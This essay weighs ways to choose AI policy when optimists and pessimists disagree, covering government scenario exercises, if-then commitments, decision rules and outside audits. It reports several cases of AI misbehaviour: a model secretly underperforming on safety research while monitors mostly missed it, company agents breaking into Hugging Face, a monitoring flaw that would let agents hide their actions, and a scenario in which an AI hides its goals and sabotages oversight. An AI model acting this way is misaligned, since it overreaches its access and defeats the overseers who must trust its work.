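The office reports that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to stress-test policies. The best-documented case is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, AI companies and others. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It reasoned that the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist.

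That choice turned the most disputed parameter back into a forecast. It also removed the futures in which a hospital reorganises around systems that never become reliable enough, or in which cheap open models help criminals attack its computers. The published case study describes how the officials worked, but does not report any decision they changed as a result.

### How the British scenarios have fared since June 2026

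Six months is too short to tell what 2030 will look like, but some details of the scenarios already look out of date. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 is still limited at producing novel insights. The discoveries of autumn 2026 showed that this is no longer true of mathematics, though it could still hold in fields where answers are hard to check.

Adoption has been more modest. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), close to the share the office gave for British firms earlier in the year. None of the scenarios in the set combines fast progress in capabilities with modest adoption. That combination may not last until 2030, but a department planning for the next two years would do well to write the scenario itself.

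Security events have resembled parts of several futures. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise in attacks since September. That resembles Open Frontier, but the agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which is closer to Slow Burn.

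One incident even faintly resembled Take-Off, in which the leading AI system secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. OpenAI disclosed in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The incident shows that a model can underperform without its developer noticing, though that is very different from a plan to seize control.

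The office expected the real future to combine elements of all five scenarios. This is sensible, but it means almost no event can count against the set as a whole. It would be fairer to judge the scenarios by whether they helped anyone prepare for what happened, which would require a record of what departments did differently because of them.

The 2023 set also became outdated quickly. The office renamed and rewrote its slowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", because AI now seems unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The office also merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced systems to make room for Augmented Growth, which it added to balance risks with opportunities. A department that tested a ten-year plan against the first set should probably test it again.

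### Forty policies and five futures in Brussels

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has gone further and used scenarios to choose among specific policies. CFG built its scenarios in a similar way, starting with 25 parameters and keeping nine that were important and fairly independent of each other. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The team then pruned and grouped the 512 possible sets of answers.

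CFG's *The future of AI* has five stories with two endings each. In Plateau, progress slows and open models spread. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete at the expense of safety. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate. In Takeoff, AI automates its own improvement.

The Plateau scenario got the timing wrong. In it, shortages of good training data and investment nearly halt progress by late 2026. But by then AI was solving famous open problems, and Xinhua reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had doubled its quarterly revenue in a year (*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, November 2026). A plateau could still come later, so the scenario remains usable for testing policies.

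CFG's pruning matters more, since it built contested beliefs into the futures. CFG dropped combinations in which alignment is unsolved but AI has not automated its own research, because it judged that less capable systems pose less risk of this kind. Some pessimists would want to keep those combinations. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered such futures unlikely. The test therefore excluded the future that supporters of open models hope for.

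For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, the team listed more than forty policy options for Europe, and seven staff members judged each one independently. They scored urgency, political feasibility and difficulty of implementation from 1 to 3, and noted the futures in which the option would be particularly valuable or could backfire. They also recorded how confident they were in recommending each option and picked their ten favourites. The team kept twenty options that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and favourites.

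An option counted as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven saw significant risks in particular futures or thought its value depended heavily on which future arrived. CFG does not name the options that met this test. In its published ratings, it describes some of the twenty as less useful in some futures, but none as harmful.

One of the twenty is a plan for "Special Compute Zones", where companies could get quick permission to build AI data centres. CFG suggests using the sites of closing coal plants, which already have strong connections to the electricity grid. Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and permits for a data centre can take more than four years. CFG expects the zones to help in every future:

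- In **Plateau** they would help Europe use AI efficiently, although the need would be less pressing.
- In **Big AI** they would offer an alternative to foreign cloud companies.
- In **Arms Race** Europe would need computing capacity under its own control for strategic reasons.
- In **Diplomacy** the sites could host secure facilities for checking that countries comply with an agreement.
- In **Takeoff** Europe would again need its own capacity, and would have no time to build it once rapid progress had begun.

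The zones would also cost governments fairly little, because private companies would pay for the data centres and build them only if there was demand. If CFG's assumptions hold, this is a good argument that the policy is robust.

### Why passing every scenario is not enough

CFG was asking whether each option would strengthen Europe's position, not whether it would make a catastrophe less likely. Pessimists who accept the Takeoff story in every detail can still disagree about whether more data centres would make it worse. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, which every large new site would make harder by giving inspectors more to watch and its owners a reason to oppose the halt. A milder pessimist might welcome the same site if it hosted inspections under a treaty.

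The same problem affects CFG's proposed "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution named after the European physics laboratory. It would have enough computing power to train its own advanced models, study safety and apply AI to problems such as climate change. CFG rates it as critical in Arms Race and Diplomacy, and sees little downside in Plateau. CFG argues that because the leading companies all pursue similar research, someone should explore other approaches in case theirs prove unsafe.

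A pessimist could reply that a new approach to building general AI might speed up everyone, whatever its inventors intended. This objection would be weaker if the institution replaced private development under a treaty, but CFG proposes it as a complement. An optimist who wants governments to promote the use of existing AI might consider the institution an expensive distraction.

CFG's procedure was unlikely to reveal such disagreements. All seven evaluators worked for the same organisation, and CFG flagged an objection only if at least three of them supported it. If two evaluators had been convinced that the compute zones were dangerous, CFG would not have flagged their objection. A better test would recruit committed optimists and pessimists, have each of them score every option in every future, and report the two groups' scores separately. An option that both groups scored well would have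 passed a much harder test than CFG's, and an option that received opposite scores from the two groups would need further work before anyone called it robust.

Another difficulty is that the options depend on each other. CFG warns governments not to pick and choose, because a CERN for AI would need the compute zones and other options have similar dependencies. Yet it acknowledges that its scoring does not capture these connections. If a pessimist rejected the zones, a government could not tell from the scores how much of the rest would still be worth doing. Some of the twenty options could clearly stand alone, such as hiring more people who understand AI. That would leave a government better prepared in any of the five futures, and both camps in the joint essay of November 2025 wanted governments to do it.

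### Writing the story in which a policy works

A rating such as "critical in Arms Race" leaves out the steps by which a policy would help. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that advocates try to write out those steps as a plausible story in which their proposal makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next. They should also check whether anyone in the story is ignoring an obvious opportunity to serve their own interests, for example whether a treaty works only because no country looks for a way around it.

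The group gives an example from its own work. It was writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that can outdo the best human programmers. The group realised that a reliable agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. So it added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology. It also changed its view of what governments should prioritise now.

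The method can also show that a policy doesn't address the problem its supporters have in mind. Suppose an American company has an AI that greatly speeds up its research but may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control, or stop and lose its lead. A law making the company liable for harm would probably not determine which it chooses. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability might still help against other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI. It advises supporters of such modest measures to imagine a scenario in which the measure matters, then ask how far that scenario departs from what they would normally expect.

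CFG's compute zones would benefit from the same treatment. Suppose that by 2029 American cloud companies own most of the data centres in the zones. One of them raises its prices sharply, and European firms looking for an alternative find that the same company owns the data centres nearby. In this story the zones have sped up construction without giving Europe the independence it needs in the Big AI future. CFG does say that ownership matters and that defence work may need European or public owners, but a rating of "essential" doesn't show how much depends on who owns the data centres. A pessimist and an optimist could each write a story about the zones and then focus their argument on the point where the stories diverge.

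The AI Futures Project admits that writing scenarios has drawbacks. Readers may argue about minor details, because a story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of. A busy official can read a list of principles much faster. Writers can become more confident without noticing the parts they glossed over. The group thinks the biggest risk is that people will plan too much around one story, since events seem more likely after people imagine them vividly. It therefore wants policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and it plans to write several scenarios.

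One reader objected that political leaders often act on ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives could mislead. The group answered that people in a story may act against their interests as long as the writer explains why. This is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the writer's judgment. A pessimist who finds it natural for companies to race and an optimist who finds it natural for regulators to step in will each think their own story is the realistic one. Scenario scrutiny is much more useful for finding gaps in a plan than for deciding whose picture of the world is right.

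### Whether these exercises improve decisions

The evidence that scenario exercises lead to better AI policy is thin. The Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* tells civil servants that considering alternative futures helps them make more resilient policies, but this only asserts that the method works. The verification example is a little stronger, since the exercise changed what its writers recommended. But it is a single case that the method's advocates chose and described, and nobody yet knows whether the new recommendation was better.

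A convincing test would compare similar teams that did and did not use scenarios, then see whose plans held up. That is difficult when the plans concern 2030. A simpler option is for a government to start recording each plan now, before and after a scenario exercise, with the reason for every change. In a few years someone could check whether the changes helped.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining scenario writing with the methods of insurers. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. One exercise specified the street corner in Atlanta where a car bomb would go off, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write equally detailed accounts of AI disasters, and separate teams of underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each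 would be.

Their mathematical model divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on past events ignores most of the danger from a new technology. As writers imagine more disasters, underwriters can include them in their estimates. In the model, this improves on relying on history alone, given certain assumptions about the cost of producing and assessing the scenarios.

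Keeping the teams separate responds well to the worry about vivid stories, because the people who assign the probabilities have not spent weeks imagining the disaster. But optimistic and pessimistic underwriters would still disagree about the chance of an AI takeover, as the two groups in the 2023 collaboration did. The proposal seems more promising for events such as cyberattacks, where insurers have some relevant experience.

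### Signposts

Testing a plan against several futures is of limited use if nobody notices which one is arriving. Planners therefore choose signposts, observable events that would show which future is arriving and trigger a change of plan. The Government Office for Science advises officials to ask what they would need to measure to know they were moving towards one of its futures, but leaves them to choose the measures and decide how to respond to the results.

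A signpost is easier to agree on than a crux because it doesn't have to change anyone's mind about the risk of catastrophe. An optimist and a pessimist could agree today, for different reasons, that hospitals should get emergency security funding if AI becomes able to plan a serious cyberattack without help.

The measure has to distinguish between futures that call for different actions. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would take. The figure rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A rise to a month would be evidence against Slow Burn. But it would not distinguish Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy, because AI is equally capable in both and only the effect on workers differs. A finance ministry would learn more from watching whether firms still hire junior staff.

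Signposts are least reliable for the danger that pessimists fear most. In Take-Off, the misaligned system hides its goals, incidents look isolated, and attempts to fix them appear to work. A government waiting for clear evidence of misalignment would never see it. It would do better to watch for signs that are harder to hide, such as the share of a company's research done by AI or the number of critical systems AI controls, and to tighten safeguards as these increase.

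### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action if a signpost is reached. Carpenter and colleagues mention that Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, has promoted such commitments for AI companies. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must have particular safeguards in place or stop. An optimist who doubts that the ability will ever appear can accept this with little sacrifice, and a pessimist gets protection if the ability does appear.

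Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, is the best-known example. It required the company to apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The Government Office for Science cites this as a case of AI crossing a critical threshold. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It therefore applied the safeguards before it was certain they were required, as a pessimist would want.

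About a week earlier, Anthropic had also made the commitment easier to meet by narrowing the security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the broader promise to stop training more powerful models if the necessary safeguards were not ready. Anthropic argued that pausing alone while its rivals continued might not make the world any safer. So the company applied stricter safeguards when its policy called for them, but dropped the promise that would have been hardest on the company to keep.

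CFG had foreseen this possibility when it built its scenarios. It listed as uncertain both whether a leading company would cross one of its own thresholds without the required safeguards and whether the company would then find a way to continue. Asking whether everyone in the story is following their incentives reveals the same weakness, because a company gains goodwill by making the promise while the threshold is far away, then has a strong reason to rewrite the promise as the threshold gets close.

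A law that set the same threshold for every developer would remove the argument about pausing alone, at least within one country. It would also need someone independent to decide when a model has reached the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic made that judgment about its own model. An outside tester would have less reason to delay the judgment, as long as the law required developers to give the tester enough access to make it.

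## How to choose when the probabilities are disputed: a worked example

Signposts can help people decide when to change course, but a funder has to spend this year's money before most of them appear. An optimist and a pessimist may agree on what each grant would achieve under either of their views and still choose different grants, because they disagree about the probabilities and may also use different decision rules. People who act on one worldview because the stakes are high are usually trying to get the best result on average, while people who test plans against several futures are usually trying to avoid a bad result in any of them.

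### Three projects and two worldviews

The figures in this example are invented. A funder can spend its budget on a campaign for a pause in AI development, on robust measures such as audits and better computer security, or on helping people adopt AI faster. The pessimist is right if AI is on course to cause a catastrophe, and the optimist is right if it is not. The payoffs measure how much good each option does compared with doing nothing, in arbitrary units.

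| Project | Payoff if the pessimist is right | Payoff if the optimist is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pause campaign | +10 | −4 |
| Robust measure | +4 | +2 |
| Faster adoption | −5 | +6 |

### Expected value

A project's expected value is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the pessimist is right, the expected values are:

- 10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4 for the pause campaign
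- 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2 for the robust measure
- −5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 11p for faster adoption

The robust measure is the best choice only when p is between 4/13 (about 0.31) and 0.5. The pause campaign is better above that range, and faster adoption is better below it.

Under this rule, people who are confident in either worldview should therefore not choose the robust measure. A pessimist who puts p at 0.9 expects 8.6 units from the pause campaign and 3.8 from the robust measure. An optimist who puts it at 0.05 expects 5.45 units from faster adoption and 2.1 from the robust measure. Either might still accept the robust measure to reach an agreement, but would not pick it if they alone controlled the money.

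The two groups' closing medians in the 2023 collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, are both below 31%, so with these payoffs both groups would fund faster adoption. But in the table, a catastrophe is only about as bad as the benefits of AI are good. If every payoff in the pessimist's column were 100 times larger, the robust measure would be best only when p is between about 0.4% and 1%. All the concerned participants would then fund the pause campaign, since their lowest closing forecast was 2.4%, and the median skeptic would still fund faster adoption.

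A funder often doesn't need an exact probability. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND book, Lempert, Popper and Bankes advise analysts to ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. If everyone's estimate of p falls on the same side of each threshold, they can agree on a project while still disagreeing about p.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses similar decisions in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risks from cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. In Sunstein's example, a regulation costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. A regulator can adopt it without knowing where in that range the benefits will fall. This reasoning doesn't help with AI risk if the disputed estimates lie on both sides of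 a threshold, as they do in the higher-stakes version of the table.

Another shortcut is to treat the two worldviews as equally likely. In the original table, the pause campaign and the robust measure would then tie at 3 units each. Sunstein objects that people who know nothing about the probabilities have no more reason to assume equal ones than any others.

### Maximin, minimax regret and robust satisficing

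Other decision rules do not use p. Under maximin, the funder picks the project whose worst possible result is best. The worst payoffs are −4 for the pause campaign, +2 for the robust measure and −5 for faster adoption, so the funder picks the robust measure.

Minimax regret instead measures how far each result falls short of the best achievable in the same world, as Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The funder works out each project's largest shortfall, or regret, and picks the project for which it is smallest. If the pessimist is right, for example, the robust measure yields 4 units and the pause campaign would have yielded 10, so the robust measure's regret is 6.

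| Project | Regret if the pessimist is right | Regret if the optimist is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause campaign | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Robust measure | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Faster adoption | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The robust measure comes out best again, as it would under a common version of robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes this rule as deciding what outcome is good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. If "good enough" means doing no net harm, the robust measure qualifies in both worlds and each of the other options qualifies in only one.

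The result depends on where the funder sets the bar. If the bar is 3 units, each project qualifies in exactly one world, so the rule ranks them equally. If it is 5 units, the robust measure qualifies in neither world. A pessimist who thinks anything less than a pause is inadequate can therefore accept robust satisficing and still reject the robust measure.

Researchers at RAND built a method called Robust Decision Making around a similar idea. They usually define a good strategy as one with small regret across a wide range of plausible futures, and use computers to search for futures in which it fails. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for new technology, and a combination of the two in 1,611 simulated futures. They found that the combination could beat the tax alone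 under some conditions, such as when new technologies could become much cheaper as production grew. They also mapped which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage, much as the thresholds of 0.31 and 0.5 do here.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes using this method for AI companies' safety policies. It argues that planning on a single set of assumptions leads either to gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or to overconfident plans that fail when the future turns out differently.

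### Splitting the budget between opposites

A funder unsure which of the two worldviews is right might give half its money to the pause campaign and half to faster adoption. If half the money has half the effect, the split yields 2.5 units if the pessimist is right and 1 unit if the optimist is right. The robust measure yields 4 and 2. The split does worse in both cases because its two halves partly cancel each other.

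Decision theorists call an option dominated if another does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. Nearly all agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, whatever the probabilities. A foundation may still have institutional reasons to split its budget, such as keeping expertise in several fields, but those reasons would have to outweigh the loss.

Diminishing returns, the usual reason to split a budget, help very little here. If half a budget achieved 80% of the benefit of a full one, it would also do 80% of the harm. The split would then yield 4 units if the pessimist is right and 1.6 if the optimist is right, which is still no better than the robust measure in either case.

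Other splits do make sense. Manski shows that minimax regret often favours dividing people or money between options when that is possible. A health service that is unsure which of two treatments is better can give each to some of its patients, to avoid giving everyone the worse one. In the table, a funder could put one sixth of its budget into the pause campaign and five sixths into the robust measure. This would yield 5 units if the pessimist is right and 1 if the optimist is right, and cut the largest regret from 6 to 5. A legislature voting on a pause can't split its decision this way, because it must either pass the pause or reject it.

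### Using a range of probabilities

Someone who can't settle on one value of p may still rule out some values. Philosophers who study imprecise probability represent such a person's opinion as a set of probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set to a committee whose members each have a definite estimate.

The committee needs a voting rule. Suppose its members' estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each votes for the project with the highest expected value. The pause campaign gets 50% of the votes, faster adoption 31% and the robust measure 19%. If members instead approve every project that they expect to do no net harm, the robust measure gets 100% approval, the pause campaign 71% and faster adoption 55%.

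Mogensen and Thorstad prefer approval voting to counting only each member's favourite because it avoids splitting the vote. If the funder listed two nearly identical pause campaigns, each might get 25% of the votes, and faster adoption would win with 31%. Under approval voting, members could support both campaigns.

Counting votes may still amount to using an ordinary probability, though. Spreading the members evenly from 0 to 1 looks very much like assuming that each value of p is equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that the members need not be rival guesses at a correct probability, since even a perfect reasoner might have no single estimate when the evidence is poor. But they are unsure how persuasive this is, and it doesn't work if the funder counts worlds instead of probabilities, because exactly one world is real. Anyone who recommends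 a project because it does well in "most" cases should explain how they weighted the cases.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests another way to express ignorance. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn distinguishes three figures:

- Belief measures the evidence for an outcome. One side in six definitely has a star, so Belief in a star is 1/6.
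- Plausibility measures what remains after removing the evidence against it. Four sides could have stars, so Plausibility is 4/6.
- A probability estimate based on the sides you have seen would be 1/3.

Experts on AI risk could likewise give three numbers that add up to one, for how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they don't know. Lohn applies this to the 2023 collaboration, where the starting medians were 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned group. Mathematically, both groups could have had the same 0.05% Belief in catastrophe. The skeptics would then have thought they had a lot of evidence against catastrophe, while the concerned group would have thought that almost nobody knew anything. Lohn thinks the groups' Beliefs probably did differ, given their arguments, but nobody asked them the questions that would show this.

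These questions seem worth asking, but the answers can't replace a decision rule, and analysts disagree about how to combine them. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, both figures are about 4% under one standard method. In the original table, a p of 4% favours faster adoption, while any p from 32% to 100% rules it out.

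### How one change alters the choice

The robust measure did well in the original table because its payoff was +4 if the pessimist is right. Suppose instead that weak audits lead people to believe dangerous systems are safe, so that its payoff in that case is −1. By expected value, the funder should then choose the pause campaign if p is above 0.4 and faster adoption if p is below 0.4, but never the robust measure. The robust measure also loses under minimax regret, because its largest regret rises to 11 while the pause campaign's stays at 10. It still wins under maximin, because its worst payoff is −1, compared with −4 for the pause campaign and −5 for faster adoption.

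Higher stakes also change the choice. If every payoff in the pessimist's column is 100 times larger, the robust measure's largest regret rises to 600, while the pause campaign's stays at 10. Someone who uses minimax regret and takes existential risk seriously may therefore support drastic action, even though the same rule favours a moderate measure at lower stakes.

The result also depends on which worldviews the funder lists. Suppose a third worldview holds that the main danger is a government using AI to seize permanent power. On this view, faster adoption is worth +5, while the pause campaign is worth −12 and the robust measure −6 because both give officials more control over AI. Faster adoption now wins under maximin, with a worst payoff of −5, but the robust measure still wins under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 11.

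If we added a world in which AI kills everyone whatever people do, all three projects would have the same worst result, so maximin would rank them equally. The ranking under minimax regret would not change, because no choice could have led to a better result in that world.

Decision theory doesn't supply the list of possibilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, warn against listing too few, which assumes knowledge one doesn't have, and against listing too many, which ignores credible evidence. An optimist and a pessimist may repeat their original dispute here, with the optimist objecting that the pessimist lists too many possibilities by including an AI takeover, and the pessimist objecting that the optimist lists too few by leaving it out.

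The camps may also disagree about the payoffs. In *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, Lempert and Turner (2020) point out that people in many policy disputes disagree about the problem as well as the solutions, while most tools for policy analysis assume they agree. They used a simulated lake to show how Robust Decision Making could help analyze such a dispute quantitatively. For AI, each camp could fill in its own payoff table, and the funder could check whether a project does well in both.

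### Is worst-case reasoning too cautious?

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) recommends maximin for AI because experts think AI might cause a catastrophe but can't calculate the chance precisely. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. But if policymakers can rely on that figure even roughly, they can use it to calculate expected value and may not need maximin.

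Maximin also doesn't necessarily favour the most drastic option. In the original table, the pause campaign's worst result is worse than the robust measure's. Tokson's own example of a suitable law is a modest Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

Critics of maximin mainly object that it ignores how much people could gain. If the pause campaign were worth +10,000 instead of +10 when the pessimist is right, the robust measure would still rank first under maximin, because the campaign's worst result would still be −4. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a planner knows how well an existing policy works but not how well a new one would. A planner who uses maximin always keeps the existing policy, however many people prefer the new one, while a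 planner who uses minimax regret switches if enough people prefer it.

Defenders of maximin reply that it is meant only for special cases. The philosopher John Rawls named three conditions that make it reasonable: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable results. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second seems wiser. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic.

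Sunstein answers that when all three conditions hold, the advice is close to trivial, because anyone would accept a small loss to avoid a catastrophe. Most real precautions require large sacrifices. Eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing large gains in health, safety and wealth. Sunstein also notes that the examples defenders of maximin have used, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

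For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Optimists care a lot about what AI could do for medicine and incomes, so maximin is a poor basis for banning AI development outright. It is better suited to precautions that require little sacrifice, but expected value would often support those too.

Minimax regret is less open to this objection because it counts missed gains as losses. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. Minimax regret also doesn't always favour gradual action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used it to compare climate policies across many possible worlds, and the robust policy cut emissions faster.

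### Options that nobody chooses

A different weakness of minimax regret is that adding a losing option can change which of the other options wins. Suppose someone adds a fourth project to the original table, a campaign for a permanent ban, which is worth +16 if the pessimist is right and −10 if the optimist is right. Its largest regret is 16, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best possible result in the pessimist's world from 10 to 16, which raises the robust measure's largest regret from 6 to 12. The pause campaign's largest regret stays at 10, so the pause campaign now wins.

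An advocate could exploit this by proposing extreme options to make a favoured one look better. Lempert, Popper and Bankes defend measuring regret partly because decision-makers don't want their choices to look foolish later compared with the alternatives they had. If a ban were really available, someone who passed it up might well regret that. This defence is reasonable for options that people could actually adopt, so a funder should at least remove impossible ones from the list.

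Mogensen and Thorstad think this reply is not enough. They would judge each project against a fixed standard, such as doing no net harm, so that adding the ban could not change whether the robust measure passes. They also argue that people who want to avoid a catastrophe care about how bad it is, not how much worse it is than the best available alternative. Human extinction would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. Their proposal solves the problem of irrelevant options, but the funder still has to choose the standard, and the result can depend on that choice.

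Lempert, Popper and Bankes also list faults that the statistician Leonard Savage found in the minimax rule. The rule gives a view the same importance however few people hold it, it can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, and people can manipulate its result by lying about their beliefs. They respond by using regret to explore a decision rather than to make it automatically. Analysts tell everyone involved where a strategy would fail, then look for a better one. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives an example in which planners use early results to think of new designs for a flood wall. Similarly, a funder who learned that audits might falsely reassure people could redesign the audits before giving up on them.

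### What would settle the choice of rule

Dominitz and Manski explain that decision theory does not rank expected value, maximin and minimax regret. One way to argue for a rule, which Mogensen and Thorstad consider, is to treat it as a practical method and judge it by its record. But researchers have used Robust Decision Making for only about 25 years, and nobody can yet see how decisions meant to help over a century or more have turned out. Existing studies mostly examine how people use and perceive these tools.

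The alternative is to argue that a rule is reasonable in itself, which leaves people comparing intuitions about examples such as Gardiner's gambles and the permanent ban. The examples still show that expected value is hard to use when the answer depends on a probability nobody can defend, that maximin goes wrong when the possible gains are large, and that minimax regret goes wrong when people can add extreme options to the list.

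Records of shorter-term decisions could provide some evidence about how well each rule works. For a three-year cybersecurity programme, for example, funders and governments could record which rule they used and what the other rules would have recommended. Someone could then compare the results across many such programmes. This would still be weak evidence about existential risk, where one very bad outcome could outweigh every earlier success.

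A funder who has to choose before then could discard dominated options, calculate the thresholds at which its choice would change, and commit to a decision rule before seeing which project the rule selects. In the example, these steps would rule out splitting the money evenly between the pause campaign and faster adoption. They would also show that the dispute over whether audits are worth +4 or −1 to a pessimist matters as much as the dispute over p.

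## Which interventions hold up under both outlooks

In the worked example, changing one payoff turned audits from a sensible compromise into a project that never has the highest expected value. Nobody knows the payoffs of real interventions that precisely, but people can often work out whether an intervention does good or harm, which is its sign. An intervention is robust in sign if it does some good whichever worldview is right, and contested in sign if it helps under one worldview and does harm under the other.

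### Disclosure and outside audits

An auditor who works inside an AI company can see how it trains its models and what has gone wrong, and can tell outsiders whether the company's account is accurate. An optimist values this as a routine check that the company is sound. A pessimist hopes the auditor will notice a model resisting control before the company notices or admits it.

By autumn 2026, companies had a strong reason to give outside evaluators more access. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI model host Hugging Face, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, a wave of admissions about similar incidents followed. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR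 researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools, but not customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

The first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out in November. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A pessimist who fears a race should take that reason seriously, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions. The assessment covered how much AI is accelerating AI research, probably the subject that companies most want to keep from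 rivals and pessimists most want to know about.

The access produced a useful second opinion. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

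*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still report a refusal to confirm. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

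Even a small team of external evaluators can find flaws in a company's AI monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week exercise that ended in August. The researchers found flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

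An audit could do harm mainly by making people trust a dangerous system. Suppose audits catch five of every ten dangerous models. If people treat the models that pass as they would have treated unaudited ones, audits halve the harm. But if companies and governments give models that pass more than twice as much access to important systems, the five that audits miss could do more harm than all ten would have. If audits catch only one dangerous model in ten, they do net harm once that access grows by more than about 11%.

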